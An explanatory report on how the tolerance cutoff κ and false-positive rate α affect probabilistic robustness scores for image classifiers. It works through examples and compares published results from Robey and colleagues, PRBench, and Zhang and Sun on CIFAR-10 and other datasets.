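# How tolerance cutoffs and false-positive rates change probabilistic robustness scores

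## What a probabilistic robustness score measures

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy with changes too small for a viewer to notice. Researchers call these small changes perturbations, and they call a classifier robust if its answers stay correct under them. A probabilistic robustness score is the share of test images on which the classifier rarely errs under random perturbations. The score depends on the classifier, on what error rate the evaluator counts as rare, and on how much evidence the evaluator requires before counting an image.

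### One image and its failure probability

Take a photograph of a ship from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. The image has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Choose a radius ε, say 8/255 or about 0.03, so that each number may move by at most eight of the 255 brightness steps. Now draw a random change for every one of the 3,072 numbers, uniformly between −ε and +ε, add the changes to the image and run the classifier. Do this again with fresh changes, many times over. The long-run fraction of runs that end in a wrong label is the failure probability of the image:

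p(x) = Pr[ h(x + δ) ≠ y ]

Here x is the image, y its correct label, h the classifier and δ the random change, which is drawn from the perturbation distribution. Evaluators usually use uniform noise, but they can also use Gaussian noise or rotate the image by a random angle. p(x) is a fixed number once the classifier, image and distribution are chosen. Nobody can compute p(x) exactly for a large network, so evaluators estimate it from a sample of perturbations.

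An image is robust in the older, worst-case sense if no perturbation δ within the radius causes an error. A single δ that causes an error produces an adversarial example, and the image is then not robust in this sense, however small the part of the neighbourhood where errors occur. The failure probability measures how much of the neighbourhood causes errors, weighted by how likely each perturbation is.

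### Why "how often" joined "whether"

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) criticised the yes-or-no question of whether a network is robust on two grounds. If someone finds a counterexample, the answer "not robust" doesn't show how robust the network is. If no counterexample exists, proving so takes a great deal of computation, because the number of possible perturbations is astronomical. (Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, put the number of neighbours of one small greyscale digit at more than 10²⁰⁰.) Webb and colleagues considered a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. The manufacturer has to decide whether to put it on the road, even though no one is likely to train it to perfection or prove it perfect. Most applications tolerate some risk, they argued, so it is enough to show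 that the probability of a violation is below a threshold.

Their definition covers any property that a network should satisfy and any distribution over inputs, and it integrates that distribution over the inputs that violate the property. One of their examples is a steering network that keeps an unmanned aircraft from colliding with another. The p(x) above is the special case in which the property is "the label stays correct" and the inputs are perturbed copies of one image. They also recognized that random sampling can miss rare violations. If one perturbation in a million causes an error, a thousand random draws will almost certainly show none. They therefore used multi-level splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a chain of less rare ones, each a step closer to failure, and multiplies the estimated probabilities along the chain.

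In *Robustness of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019) objected that worst-case definitions presuppose an adversary. In settings without one, inputs come from ordinary processes, and an error on a very improbable input may be acceptable. They also thought that checking one image at a time was too weak, because it gives no assurance about unchecked images. Their definition therefore covers the whole network at once. It applies to pairs of inputs drawn from the real-world distribution, on the condition that the two inputs are close together. The network is probabilistically robust if, with at least a stated probability, the distance between its two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. The definition does not count passing images. The paper proposed an algorithm for the check but reported no experiments.

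Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022) drew a third argument from safety engineering in *PRoA*. They cited ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide on safety standards, for the principle that some risk remains after every protective measure, and compared a classifier to a wireless network, which is fit for use even though it occasionally loses a message. They also considered a wider range of perturbations, such as the rotation and blur in pictures from a camera on a bumpy road. These change each pixel far more than faint noise does, but a person can still read the pictures easily.

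Robey, Chamon and colleagues introduced the score in its current form in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022). They wanted a middle ground between two kinds of training. A network trained on ordinary images is accurate but brittle, while one trained on worst-case perturbations (adversarial training) resists attack better but is less accurate on clean images. They assumed that a few rare perturbations cause most of this loss of accuracy, so they aimed for robustness "to most rather than to all" perturbations. For a simplified problem with two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier, they showed that at any fixed positive tolerance up to one half, the gap between the best achievable probabilistic robustness and the best achievable clean performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the number of input dimensions d grows. At a tolerance of exactly zero, the gap remains. How far this result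 applies to deep networks on photographs has to be tested empirically, but it explains why the two notions of robustness can differ so sharply in high dimensions.

### From p(x) to a score

The calculation has three steps. First, the evaluator draws n perturbations for each test image, runs the classifier on all of them and counts the errors, k. The fraction k/n estimates p(x). The radius ε and the perturbation distribution determine which p(x) the evaluator is estimating, and n determines how precise the estimate can be. Robey and colleagues used 100 draws per image.

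The next step is to check the image against the tolerance κ, the largest failure probability at which an image still counts as robust. The simple way is to compare k/n, the fraction of draws the classifier gets wrong, directly with κ. With 100 draws and κ = 0.01, an image passes if the classifier errs on at most one draw. The more careful way is to use a statistical test, which also requires a false-positive rate α.

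Last, the evaluator counts the images that pass and divides by the number of images tested, N. The result is the probabilistic robust accuracy:

score = (number of images that pass) / N

Researchers choose which images to include in N. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that compares training methods, includes only images that the classifier labels correctly before any perturbation.

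Counting the images that pass the cutoff is different from averaging 1 − p(x) over all the test images, which gives the mean perturbed accuracy. Mu and Lim call this average tower robustness. Suppose one classifier fails on 2% of the perturbations of every image, and another always fails on 2% of the images and never fails on the rest. Both have a mean perturbed accuracy of 98%. At κ = 0.01, with p(x) known exactly, the first scores 0% and the second 98%. The cutoff makes the score depend on how failures are spread over the images, which the average doesn't reflect, and on the value chosen for κ.

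Because of that dependence, κ and α deserve their own name. Mu and Lim call them "help values", and "helper parameters" is a fair description. The evaluator picks both, and neither is a property of the model. The evaluator also picks ε and the perturbation distribution, but these describe the disturbance the model should withstand, and even the plain average needs them. The helper parameters are needed only to turn a failure probability into a pass or no-pass verdict.

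### Deciding from a sample

The error rate in a sample, k/n, can differ from the true failure probability. For example, an image with a true failure probability of 3% may, by luck, produce no errors in 30 draws. It would then pass at a tolerance of κ = 0.01 if k/n were compared directly with κ. A hypothesis test limits how often this kind of luck determines the result.

The procedure starts from the unfavourable assumption, the null hypothesis, which in Mu and Lim's set-up is that p(x) exceeds κ. The image passes only if the sample would be surprising under that assumption. To measure the surprise, they suppose that p(x) equals κ exactly, the most lenient version of the unfavourable case, and compute the probability of seeing k errors or fewer in n draws:

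p-value = Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) κⁱ (1 − κ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n draws are errors. A small p-value means so few errors would be unlikely if the failure probability were as high as κ. The evaluator fixes a limit α in advance, often 0.05, and passes the image if the p-value is at or below it.

Mu and Lim work through a case with two errors in 30 draws and κ = 0.01. The p-value is 0.9967, meaning that a classifier with a failure probability of exactly 1% would make two or fewer errors almost every time. The sample therefore gives no reason to believe that p(x) is below 1%, and the image does not pass. With a looser cutoff of κ = 0.1, an image with no errors in 30 draws would pass, because its p-value is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042, which is just under 0.05.

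A false positive is an image that passes although its failure probability exceeds κ. The false-positive rate α is an upper bound on the probability that any such image passes, and 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, an image over the cutoff therefore does not pass at least 95% of the time over repeated samples of perturbations.

α is the test's false-positive rate. The chance that an image that has passed is really over the cutoff is a different quantity, which also depends on how many fragile images were in the test set. Mu and Lim use α as a false-positive rate in their derivation, but their table of definitions confusingly describes it as a limit on the probability that p(x) exceeds κ. A hypothesis test supports only the false-positive reading, because p(x) is fixed for a given image and only the draws vary from sample to sample.

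Not every score involves such a test. Robey and colleagues compare the observed fraction with the tolerance and do not use α. Notation also varies between papers, and several symbols change meaning. This report uses ε, κ and α as Mu and Lim do.

| Source | Radius | Tolerance | Error level of the test | Letters with another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mu and Lim | ε | κ | α | p also marks the type of distance |
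| Robey and colleagues | ε | ρ | none | α is a variable in the training objective |
| Zhang and colleagues, PRBench | γ | ρ | none | κ is the number of classes |
| Zhang and colleagues, PRoA | Θ, a range of transformation settings | τ | δ | ε is also the error of an estimate |
| Webb and colleagues | ε | none | none | p(x) is the distribution of inputs |
| Mangal and colleagues | δ | ε | none | k is the permitted stretch between outputs |

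### Random noise and deliberate search

A high score is evidence about random perturbations and does not show that a classifier is safe against someone who searches for errors. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 without any defence, and its clean accuracy was 94.85%. Under uniform noise of radius 0.03, its mean accuracy on the images it had originally labelled correctly was 97.64%, so about two random perturbations in a hundred caused an error. Under AutoAttack, a suite of algorithms that search for a perturbation the network gets wrong, its accuracy was 0.0%. The attack figure covers all test images and the noise figure only those originally labelled correctly, but this does not explain the contrast, because a network that gets almost every test image wrong under attack must also get almost all of that subset wrong.

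The two results are compatible because the input has so many dimensions. In a linear classifier whose 3,072 inputs all have weights of equal size, some positive and some negative, the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. An attacker changes each input in the harmful direction, so the effects add up. For uniform noise, the attacker shifts the output by √(3 × 3,072) = 96 times the typical random shift. A ResNet is not linear, so 96 is not an estimate for one, but the example shows how a network can withstand nearly all random noise of a given radius and still fail on a chosen perturbation of the same radius.

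Adversarial training can greatly increase accuracy under AutoAttack while barely changing mean perturbed accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained the same architecture against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly adjusts the image in the direction that most increases the network's error. Mean perturbed accuracy rose by two points, to 99.63%, while accuracy under AutoAttack rose from zero to 46.34%.

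Probabilistic robustness scores and accuracy under attack can rank models in opposite orders. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, the network that Robey and colleagues trained for probabilistic robustness scored 88.55% at κ = 0.01, against 82.32% for a PGD-trained network. Under a PGD attack, the first network's accuracy was 0.71% and the second's was 47.07%. The first network had the higher probabilistic score because its clean accuracy was higher, at 93.82% against 84.38%. Its score was about five points below its clean accuracy, compared with about two points for the PGD-trained network.

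## The failure-probability cutoff

At a tolerance of κ = 0.01, Robey and colleagues measured scores of 88.55% for their own network and 82.32% for a PGD-trained one. At κ = 0.1, which lets an image pass with ten times as many errors, the same networks scored 91.45% and 83.18%. The first score rose by almost three points and the second by less than one because the two networks' failure probabilities are spread differently over the test images.

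### One point on a curve

Suppose the evaluator knows p(x) exactly for every test image, leaving aside the problem of estimating it from a sample. The score at κ is then

S(κ) = (number of test images with p(x) ≤ κ) / N

S is the cumulative distribution function of p(x), and a published score is its value at one κ. S never falls as κ grows, because an image with a failure probability of at most 0.01 also passes at κ = 0.05.

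A ten-image example shows how large the effect can be. A classifier's failure probabilities on the images are 0, 0, 0, 0.002, 0.008, 0.03, 0.04, 0.08, 0.2 and 0.6.

| Tolerance κ | Images that pass | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.01 | 5 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 7 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 80% |

An evaluator could truthfully report any of these four numbers for the same classifier. (Its mean perturbed accuracy, which needs no cutoff, is 90.4%.)

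The curve rises in steps, one for each distinct failure probability. No image in the example has a failure probability between 0.08 and 0.2, so the score is 80% whether the evaluator picks 0.08, 0.1 or 0.19. Two images have failure probabilities between 0.02 and 0.05, so moving the cutoff across that short interval changes the score by 20 points. In general, the difference between the scores at two cutoffs is the share of images with failure probabilities between them, so the score is sensitive to κ where many images have p(x) near κ.

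The cutoff also determines which improvements change the score. If the engineers lower the sixth image's failure probability from 0.03 to 0.009, the score at κ = 0.01 rises from 50% to 60%, although the average failure probability falls by only 0.2 percentage points. If they instead lower the worst image's failure probability from 0.6 to 0.11, the average falls by 4.9 percentage points, but none of the four scores changes.

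At κ = 0, an image passes only if its failure probability is zero. This requirement is slightly weaker than worst-case robustness, because the model can still misclassify the image under a set of perturbations that has probability zero, such as a single point in a continuous range.

The simplified problem that Robey and colleagues analysed, with two Gaussian classes and a linear classifier, gives the cutoff a geometric meaning. The noise is uniform within a ball of radius ε in d dimensions, and an error occurs when the noise carries an input across the boundary between the classes. When d is large, a correctly classified input passes at κ if its distance from the boundary is at least about

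v(κ) = ε · Φ⁻¹(1 − κ) / √d

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and Φ⁻¹(1 − κ) is 1.28 at κ = 0.1 and 2.33 at κ = 0.01. With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the required distance is 2.3% of ε at κ = 0.1, 4.2% at κ = 0.01 and 8.6% at a tolerance of one in a million. Zero tolerance requires the whole of ε. Moving κ from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore affects only the inputs in a thin band beside the boundary. If few inputs lie there, the curve is flat over that range. Deep networks have curved boundaries, so these percentages don't apply to them, but the same reasoning helps explain why some networks' scores barely change with κ.

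### Steep and flat curves in PRBench

In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues scored each of their networks at three cutoffs. The table shows the scores under uniform noise of radius 0.03 for five of the ten ResNet-18 networks they trained on CIFAR-10. "Random noise" means they added one random perturbation to each training image. CVaR is a training method from Robey and colleagues that concentrates on the worst perturbations in a random sample. TRADES is adversarial training with an added penalty when the network's outputs on the attacked and clean images differ.

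| Training | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.05 | κ = 0.01 | Fall from 0.1 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.04% | 93.48% | 89.82% | 5.22 points |
| Random noise | 97.78% | 97.02% | 94.90% | 2.88 points |
| CVaR | 96.63% | 95.49% | 92.56% | 4.07 points |
| PGD | 99.05% | 98.73% | 98.01% | 1.04 points |
| TRADES | 98.88% | 98.68% | 98.22% | 0.66 points |

The last column is the share of images with a measured failure probability above 1% and up to 10%. These make up about one in twenty of the images that the standard network labels correctly, and about one in a hundred for the PGD network.

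PGD training leads standard training by 4.01 points at κ = 0.1, 5.25 at κ = 0.05 and 8.19 at κ = 0.01, so its benefit looks about twice as large at the strictest cutoff as at the loosest. Comparing the shares of images that do not pass gives a steadier result. Those shares are 4.96%, 6.52% and 10.18% for the standard network and 0.95%, 1.27% and 1.99% for the PGD network, so the standard network has just over five times as many such images at every cutoff. The gap in points doubles because both shares roughly double between the loosest and strictest cutoffs.

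The order of two networks can also depend on κ. PGD is 0.17 points ahead of TRADES at κ = 0.1 and 0.21 points behind at κ = 0.01. On the standard CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images, the second difference is about 21 images, which is too few to conclude much from the swap.

### A reversal between standard and adversarial training

Robey and colleagues' experiments contain a much larger swap. They tested their method, PRL, on the image datasets CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). The noise was uniform, with a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other two. They used a four-layer network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for the rest, and scored every network at κ = 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. With 100 perturbations per image, these cutoffs allow ten, five and one error, respectively.

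They compared PRL with nine other methods on CIFAR-10. Two, TERM and N-HMC, are also designed to balance average and worst-case performance, and do so by giving extra weight to large losses. Five are forms of adversarial training: PGD, TRADES, MART, DALE and FGSM, which uses a quick one-step attack. The other two are standard training and training with random noise.

| Training | κ = 0.1 | κ = 0.05 | κ = 0.01 | Clean accuracy | Mean perturbed accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack |
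|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.35% | 84.20% | 79.17% | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% |
| Random noise | 86.35% | 84.15% | 79.19% | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% |
| TERM | 84.42% | 82.11% | 76.46% | 93.19% | 89.95% | 8.93% |
| N-HMC | 79.50% | 77.96% | 74.76% | 85.07% | 84.41% | 3.24% |
| FGSM | 83.76% | 83.50% | 82.85% | 84.96% | 84.65% | 43.50% |
| PGD | 83.18% | 82.90% | 82.32% | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% |
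| TRADES | 79.38% | 79.12% | 78.65% | 80.42% | 80.25% | 48.54% |
| MART | 80.44% | 80.21% | 79.62% | 81.54% | 81.32% | 48.90% |
| DALE | 83.77% | 83.53% | 82.90% | 84.83% | 84.69% | 50.02% |
| PRL | 91.45% | 90.63% | 88.55% | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% |

Standard training is 3.17 points ahead of PGD training at κ = 0.1 and 3.15 points behind at κ = 0.01. If the table had only the κ = 0.1 column, standard training would have looked more robust. The standard network's score is high at first but drops steeply as κ shrinks, while the PGD network's score is low and flat, so the curves cross between 0.05 and 0.01. The PGD network scores low here, but not in PRBench, mainly because the two papers divide by different totals. According to Zhang and colleagues, Robey and colleagues included images that the network mislabels before any perturbation in the total, unlike PRBench. A network with a clean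 accuracy of 84% is then unlikely to score much above 84%.

PRL has the highest score at all three cutoffs on all three collections, so the choice among these cutoffs changes the size of its lead but not its rank. On CIFAR-10, it leads the best rival by 5.10 points at κ = 0.1, 6.43 at κ = 0.05 and 5.65 at κ = 0.01, where the closest rival is DALE. Robey and colleagues wrote that the lead at κ = 0.01 was more than six points, but the figure in their table reaches six only after rounding. On SVHN, the lead grows from 0.63 to 1.82 points as κ tightens from 0.1 to 0.01. On MNIST, it stays between 0.20 and 0.30 points.

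They also wrote that PRL's lead widens as the tolerance becomes stricter. On CIFAR-10, it does widen over the four rivals that do not use adversarial training, growing from 5.10 to 9.38 points over standard training, for example. But it shrinks over all five adversarial methods, including from 7.68 to 5.65 points over DALE and from 8.27 to 6.23 over PGD. This is because PRL's score falls by 2.90 points between the loosest and the strictest cutoff, less than the scores of the non-adversarial methods and more than those of the adversarial ones.

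### Training towards a cutoff

PRL has a tail parameter of its own, which its designers set during training. They could not train directly on the number of images that pass, because a tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves that number as it was, and the training algorithm then has no direction to follow. They used a smooth substitute from finance, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). For each training image, the algorithm draws 20 random perturbations and computes the loss on each, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct label. CVaR is the average loss over the worst share ρ of the perturbations:

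CVaR = min over t of [ t + (1/ρ) · average of max(loss − t, 0) ]

The best value of t is the loss that only a share ρ of the perturbations exceed. The other term adds the average amount by which those perturbations' losses exceed t. CVaR equals the average loss over all perturbations when ρ = 1 and approaches the worst loss as ρ approaches zero. Because CVaR averages losses that are at least t, a low CVaR guarantees that t is low as well.

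Robey and colleagues use the letter ρ for both this training parameter and the cutoff in the score, but the two can have different values. They chose the training parameter by cross-validation, training with eight values from 0.01 to 4 and comparing the results on held-out data. Values above 1 cannot represent a share of perturbations and are only settings of the algorithm. To their surprise, larger training values tended to give higher probabilistic robustness scores. They suspected that training was unstable at small values, which is plausible because the worst 1% of 20 draws is on average a fifth of a draw, leaving very little to learn from.

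Choosing the training parameter by the score at κ = 0.01 tunes the network to the cutoff used to judge it. That is sensible if the application requires κ = 0.01, but in a comparison of methods it favours those that have a suitable parameter to tune. Robey and colleagues don't say which score they used to choose the parameter. They tuned TERM and N-HMC by cross-validation too, but ran TRADES and MART with weights taken from earlier papers. They also compared methods by average CVaR on test images, with the tail set to the worst 5% of perturbations. PRL did best, but PRL minimizes the same kind of quantity in training.

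PRBench is a useful check because it comes from a group that did not design CVaR training. In its CIFAR-10 results, training with random noise beat CVaR on clean accuracy, by 94.17% to 89.91%, and on the probabilistic score at all three cutoffs. In the earlier experiments, PRL had beaten random noise by more than nine points at κ = 0.01. Different denominators can't explain this reversal, since the noise-trained network in PRBench labels more images correctly and a larger share of those images pass. The two groups may have set the tail parameter differently, or their training procedures may have differed in other ways. The size of PRL's advantage is therefore less certain than it appears from the original table.

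### The highest score any classifier could reach

Some images are ambiguous, and no classifier can be right about all of them. If images that look exactly like a given one show a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time, the best possible answer is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. The average of this unavoidable error over all inputs is the Bayes error:

Bayes error = E[ 1 − max over k of Pr(y = k | x) ]

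Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, studied how much Bayes error limits the probabilistic score and how the limit depends on κ. They count an input as robust if the classifier labels it correctly and gives a different label to at most a fraction κ of its perturbed copies. They point out that uncertain labels also occur in real data, including more than a third of the images in CIFAR-10H, a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from many people.

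The argument begins with the best possible classifier, which always gives an input the label that is most common among its perturbed copies. The cutoff κ must be below one half, since otherwise two different labels could both be common enough to count as stable. If a classifier gives an input a minority label, at least half of the copies therefore have a different label, and the input fails. Switching to the majority label cannot make that input's result worse.

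Zhang and Sun tested this by replacing a network's answer with a vote over 100 random perturbations of the input. At κ = 0.1 the vote raised the score in all twelve combinations of four datasets and three training methods. On CIFAR-10, with a radius of 2/255, the score rose from 76.07% to 81.38% for a network trained with data augmentation, but only from 90.63% to 90.77% for a CVaR-trained network.

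The next step concerns what happens when an input moves a short distance. Its set of possible perturbed copies mostly overlaps with the old one, so the share of copies with a given label changes gradually. Around an input that passes, this share is at least 1 − κ, and the best classifier's label can change only once it has fallen to one half. Each passing input must therefore have a small region around it that contains no errors at all. For uniform noise that changes each of d values by at most ε, Zhang and Sun give the radius of this region as

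ε · (1 − (2κ)^(1/d))

The formula comes from taking two passing inputs with different labels, as close together as possible, and placing the boundary halfway between them. The radius equals ε at κ = 0 and is zero at κ = 0.5. Between these values, it depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With two dimensions, the radius is 86% of ε at κ = 0.01, 55% at κ = 0.1 and 11% at κ = 0.4. With 3,072 dimensions, it is 0.13% of ε at κ = 0.01 and 0.05% at κ = 0.1.

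The probabilistic score at radius ε therefore cannot exceed the best worst-case accuracy at the smaller radius. An earlier result by the same two researchers gives an upper limit on worst-case accuracy in terms of the Bayes error. Requiring every input to share a label with all its neighbours blurs the classes together, which increases their overlap. A smaller radius means less blurring, so the limit on the probabilistic score rises with κ and always lies between the limits on worst-case accuracy and clean accuracy.

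In their experiments at κ = 0.1, the limit for the image datasets, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), was close to the limit on clean accuracy and more than 27 points above the limit on worst-case accuracy. For Chan, an artificial two-dimensional dataset with finely interleaved classes, it was instead close to the worst-case limit and more than 20 points below the clean one. When they varied κ from 0 to 0.5 on Chan and on Moons, another two-dimensional dataset, the limit rose steeply at first and then levelled off, with a reported slope above 3 at κ = 0.1 and below 0.02 at κ = 0.4.

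Robey and colleagues had found a similar jump at zero tolerance in the amount of training data needed for learning. For any small positive tolerance, they constructed a family of classifiers for which learning at that tolerance takes no more examples, up to a constant factor, than ordinary learning. Learning the same family at zero tolerance takes a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of one over that positive tolerance. They built these families for the proof, so the result shows that such a jump can happen but doesn't establish that it happens for networks in use.

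For photographs, the theoretical limit should therefore be almost the same at κ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, because the error-free region is tiny at both. The standard network in PRBench loses five points between these cutoffs, probably because of the network itself rather than the ambiguity of the images.

How close real networks come to the limit is harder to determine. Zhang and Sun found that the CVaR-trained network was within 0.2 points of it on CIFAR-10 and about four points below it on average on the other datasets. But calculating the limit requires the probability of each class at each input, which nobody knows for photographs. They had to estimate it, and estimates of probability densities in thousands of dimensions are too rough for a gap of 0.2 points to show that CIFAR-10 has almost no room left for improvement.

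### Where a value of κ could come from

Robey and colleagues set three requirements for their framework, one of which was an interpretable parameter. They contrasted the tolerance, which can be read directly as a share of perturbations, with the parameters of TERM and N-HMC, which have no clear relation to how robust the resulting network is.

Another reason to set a cutoff for each input is that an average over all inputs can hide a serious failure on one of them. Suppose a car passes the same stop sign every morning, and its classifier misreads that sign in 60% of weather and lighting conditions. Excellent results on thousands of other signs do not make the junction safer, but they can keep the average high. Any reasonable cutoff would count this sign as not robust.

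Mu and Lim object that κ is a new parameter whose value must be justified, that it complicates evaluation, and that different values of κ make fair comparison difficult. They also find the resulting score harder to interpret because it is a probability about a probability, the chance that a random input's chance of error is below some level. This does not really contradict Robey and colleagues, because the cutoff is easy to understand for one input even though the score is harder to understand for a whole model.

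The published values strongly support Mu and Lim's argument about justification. Robey and colleagues chose 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 without explaining why, and PRBench uses the same three. Zhang and Sun used 0.1 by default, citing Robey and colleagues. They also noted that researchers have accepted anywhere from 1% to 50% bad perturbations. Raising the cutoff from 1% to 50% raises the score of the ten-image classifier above from 50% to 90%.

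Zhang and Sun defend a tolerance above zero by observing that aviation safety certification requires the probability of a violation to stay below a nonzero threshold. This supports having a cutoff but does not help in choosing between 0.1 and 0.001, and Zhang and Sun do not convert an aviation threshold into a value of κ.

Such a conversion is possible in principle. For example, a car might read ten signs an hour, with one misreading in a hundred leading to a dangerous situation. If the safety requirement allows one dangerous situation in 10,000 hours of driving, the car may misread 100 of the 100,000 signs it reads in that time, or one in a thousand. Applying this limit to each sign separately gives a κ of 0.001, ten times stricter than the strictest value in the tables above.

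The calculation has several weak points. It needs figures for how often misreadings cause danger, which may be hard to obtain. The perturbation distribution has to resemble the rain, glare and dirt that the car will meet, and uniform pixel noise does not. The requirement limits the total number of dangerous situations, so it constrains the average failure probability over all signs. A cutoff of 0.001 for each sign is therefore sufficient but not necessary, since a few signs could be worse if the others were better. If some signs do not pass, κ sets no limit on how often the car misreads them, so the requirement may be violated even with a high score.

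Despite these difficulties, a cutoff from such a calculation would at least rest on assumptions that others could challenge, unlike a round number. It would also require more draws per image. An image that fails on 1% of perturbations, ten times the share allowed at κ = 0.001, still produces no errors in 100 draws more than a third of the time.

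## The false-positive rate of the per-input test

Comparing k/n directly with κ, as Robey and colleagues did, makes many verdicts depend on chance. With 100 draws, an image with a failure probability just above κ passes about 58% of the time when κ = 0.1 and about 74% of the time when κ = 0.01.

Control engineers encountered the same problem much earlier. In *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2003) estimated how often a control system with uncertain parameters still meets its requirements. They warned that comparing the observed rate with the required one can be very misleading, needs a very large sample to be reliable, and doesn't show the engineer how reliable the result is. A hypothesis test addresses the last problem because the evaluator chooses the error rate in advance.

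### From α to a number of permitted errors

The p-value rule from the first section fixes the largest number of errors with which an image can pass, so the evaluator can work this number out before running the classifier. With n independent draws, it is

c = the largest k for which Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) κⁱ (1 − κ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ α

If the sum exceeds α even at k = 0, no image can pass. Statisticians call the test exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation.

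The formula uses only the boundary value κ, but it also covers every failure probability above κ. We can model each draw as a uniform random number between 0 and 1, with the classifier making an error whenever that number is below p(x). For the same random numbers, raising p(x) can only add errors, so a low error count becomes less likely. Among images over the tolerance, those just above it therefore have the best chance of passing, and that chance is at most α.

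Mu and Lim use κ = α = 0.1 by default. With these values, a test that permits no errors needs at least 22 draws, because 0.9²¹ is 0.109, which is above α, and 0.9²² is 0.098. An image with a failure probability of 0.11 then passes with probability 0.89²², or about 7.7%, and an image with a failure probability of 0.2 passes with probability of only 0.7%. So α is an upper bound on the false-positive rate, and most images well over the tolerance pass far less often than α allows.

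The same test can be stated as a confidence limit. The evaluator finds the failure probability at which k or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly α, which is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper limit. The image passes if this limit is at most κ. At α = 0.05 and κ = 0.1, an image with four errors in 100 draws passes because its upper limit is 8.9%, while an image with five errors does not pass because its limit is just above 10%.

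Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used a limit of this kind for a different purpose. Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's answer with the label it gives most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. They computed a lower confidence limit on the probability of that label and converted it into a radius within which no perturbation can change the smoothed answer.

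### How far a larger α raises the score

Once the evaluator has collected the data, each image has a fixed p-value. An image that passes at α = 0.01 has a p-value of at most 0.01, so it also passes at α = 0.05 and α = 0.1. Raising α can therefore only add passes. Mu and Lim object that evaluators can inflate their scores by choosing larger values of κ and α.

The table shows how much α can change the measured score of the ten-image classifier from the previous section, whose true score at κ = 0.1 is 80%. Each score in the table is the average an evaluator would get over many repetitions with 100 draws per image.

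| Rule at κ = 0.1 | Errors permitted in 100 draws | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test with α = 0.001 | 1 | 51% |
| Test with α = 0.01 | 3 | 61% |
| Test with α = 0.05 | 4 | 65% |
| Test with α = 0.1 | 5 | 69% |
| Direct comparison of k/n with κ | 10 | 78% |

The score rises by 18 points between α = 0.001 and α = 0.1, almost entirely because robust images pass more often. At a small α, 100 draws are too little evidence to pass robust images with failure probabilities such as 0.03 and 0.04. False positives add almost nothing to the rise, because the two images over the tolerance have failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 and hardly ever pass. Even at α = 0.1, the largest value in the table, this classifier's average score is below its true score.

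The result is different when many images have failure probabilities just above the tolerance. If every image has a failure probability of 0.11, the true score at κ = 0.1 is zero. At α = 0.1, the test gives an average score of 7.7% with 22 draws and 3.0% with 100. Direct comparison with 100 draws would give an average score of 45%.

In general, if S(κ) is the true score, false positives can lift the average score to at most

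S(κ) + α (1 − S(κ))

At α = 0.1, this allows up to ten points of inflation when no image is robust, but only two points when 80% are. Underestimation has no comparable limit, and a strict test with few draws can give a score far below the true one, as in the table's top row.

The score also changes with α in steps, because the number of errors is a whole number. In the first section's example of 30 draws at κ = 0.1, an image with no errors passes at α = 0.05, while an image with one error has a p-value of 0.184. Raising α from 0.05 to 0.1 therefore changes neither the pass rule nor the score.

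### Three error rates that are easy to confuse

Mu and Lim write that α "also represents the failure rate of our conclusion", a phrase that could refer to any of three rates. The first is the false-positive rate, the only one that α limits. The second is the false-pass share, the fraction of all tested images that are non-robust but pass. The third is the error rate among passes, the fraction of passing images that are non-robust. Most people would want to know this third rate when an image passes.

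Let r be the share of images that are robust, a the average chance that a non-robust image passes, and b the average chance that a robust image passes. Then, on average,

false-pass share = (1 − r) a

error rate among passes ≈ (1 − r) a / [ (1 − r) a + r b ]

The next table shows the worst case at α = 0.1, in which every non-robust image passes 10% of the time, assuming that every robust image passes.

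| Robust images | Average score | False-pass share | Error rate among passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 91% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 55% | 5% | 9% |
| 10% | 19% | 9% | 47% |

The false-positive rate is 10% in every row, yet almost half of the passes in the bottom row are wrong, because robust images are so rare there that the false positives nearly match them in number. The share of wrong passes also rises when the test misses robust images. If half the images are robust but only a third of those pass, 23% of passes are wrong, compared with 9% when all the robust images pass.

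These figures describe repeated evaluations of the same image, not the probability that a particular verdict is wrong, because p(x) is fixed for a given image. If p(x) is 0.11 and the tolerance is 0.1, every pass is a mistake, and the 7.7% above is the share of repeated evaluations that would pass. Similarly, Cohen and colleagues' procedure either abstains or returns a label and a radius, and the probability that it returns a false guarantee is at most α "over the randomness in" the procedure.

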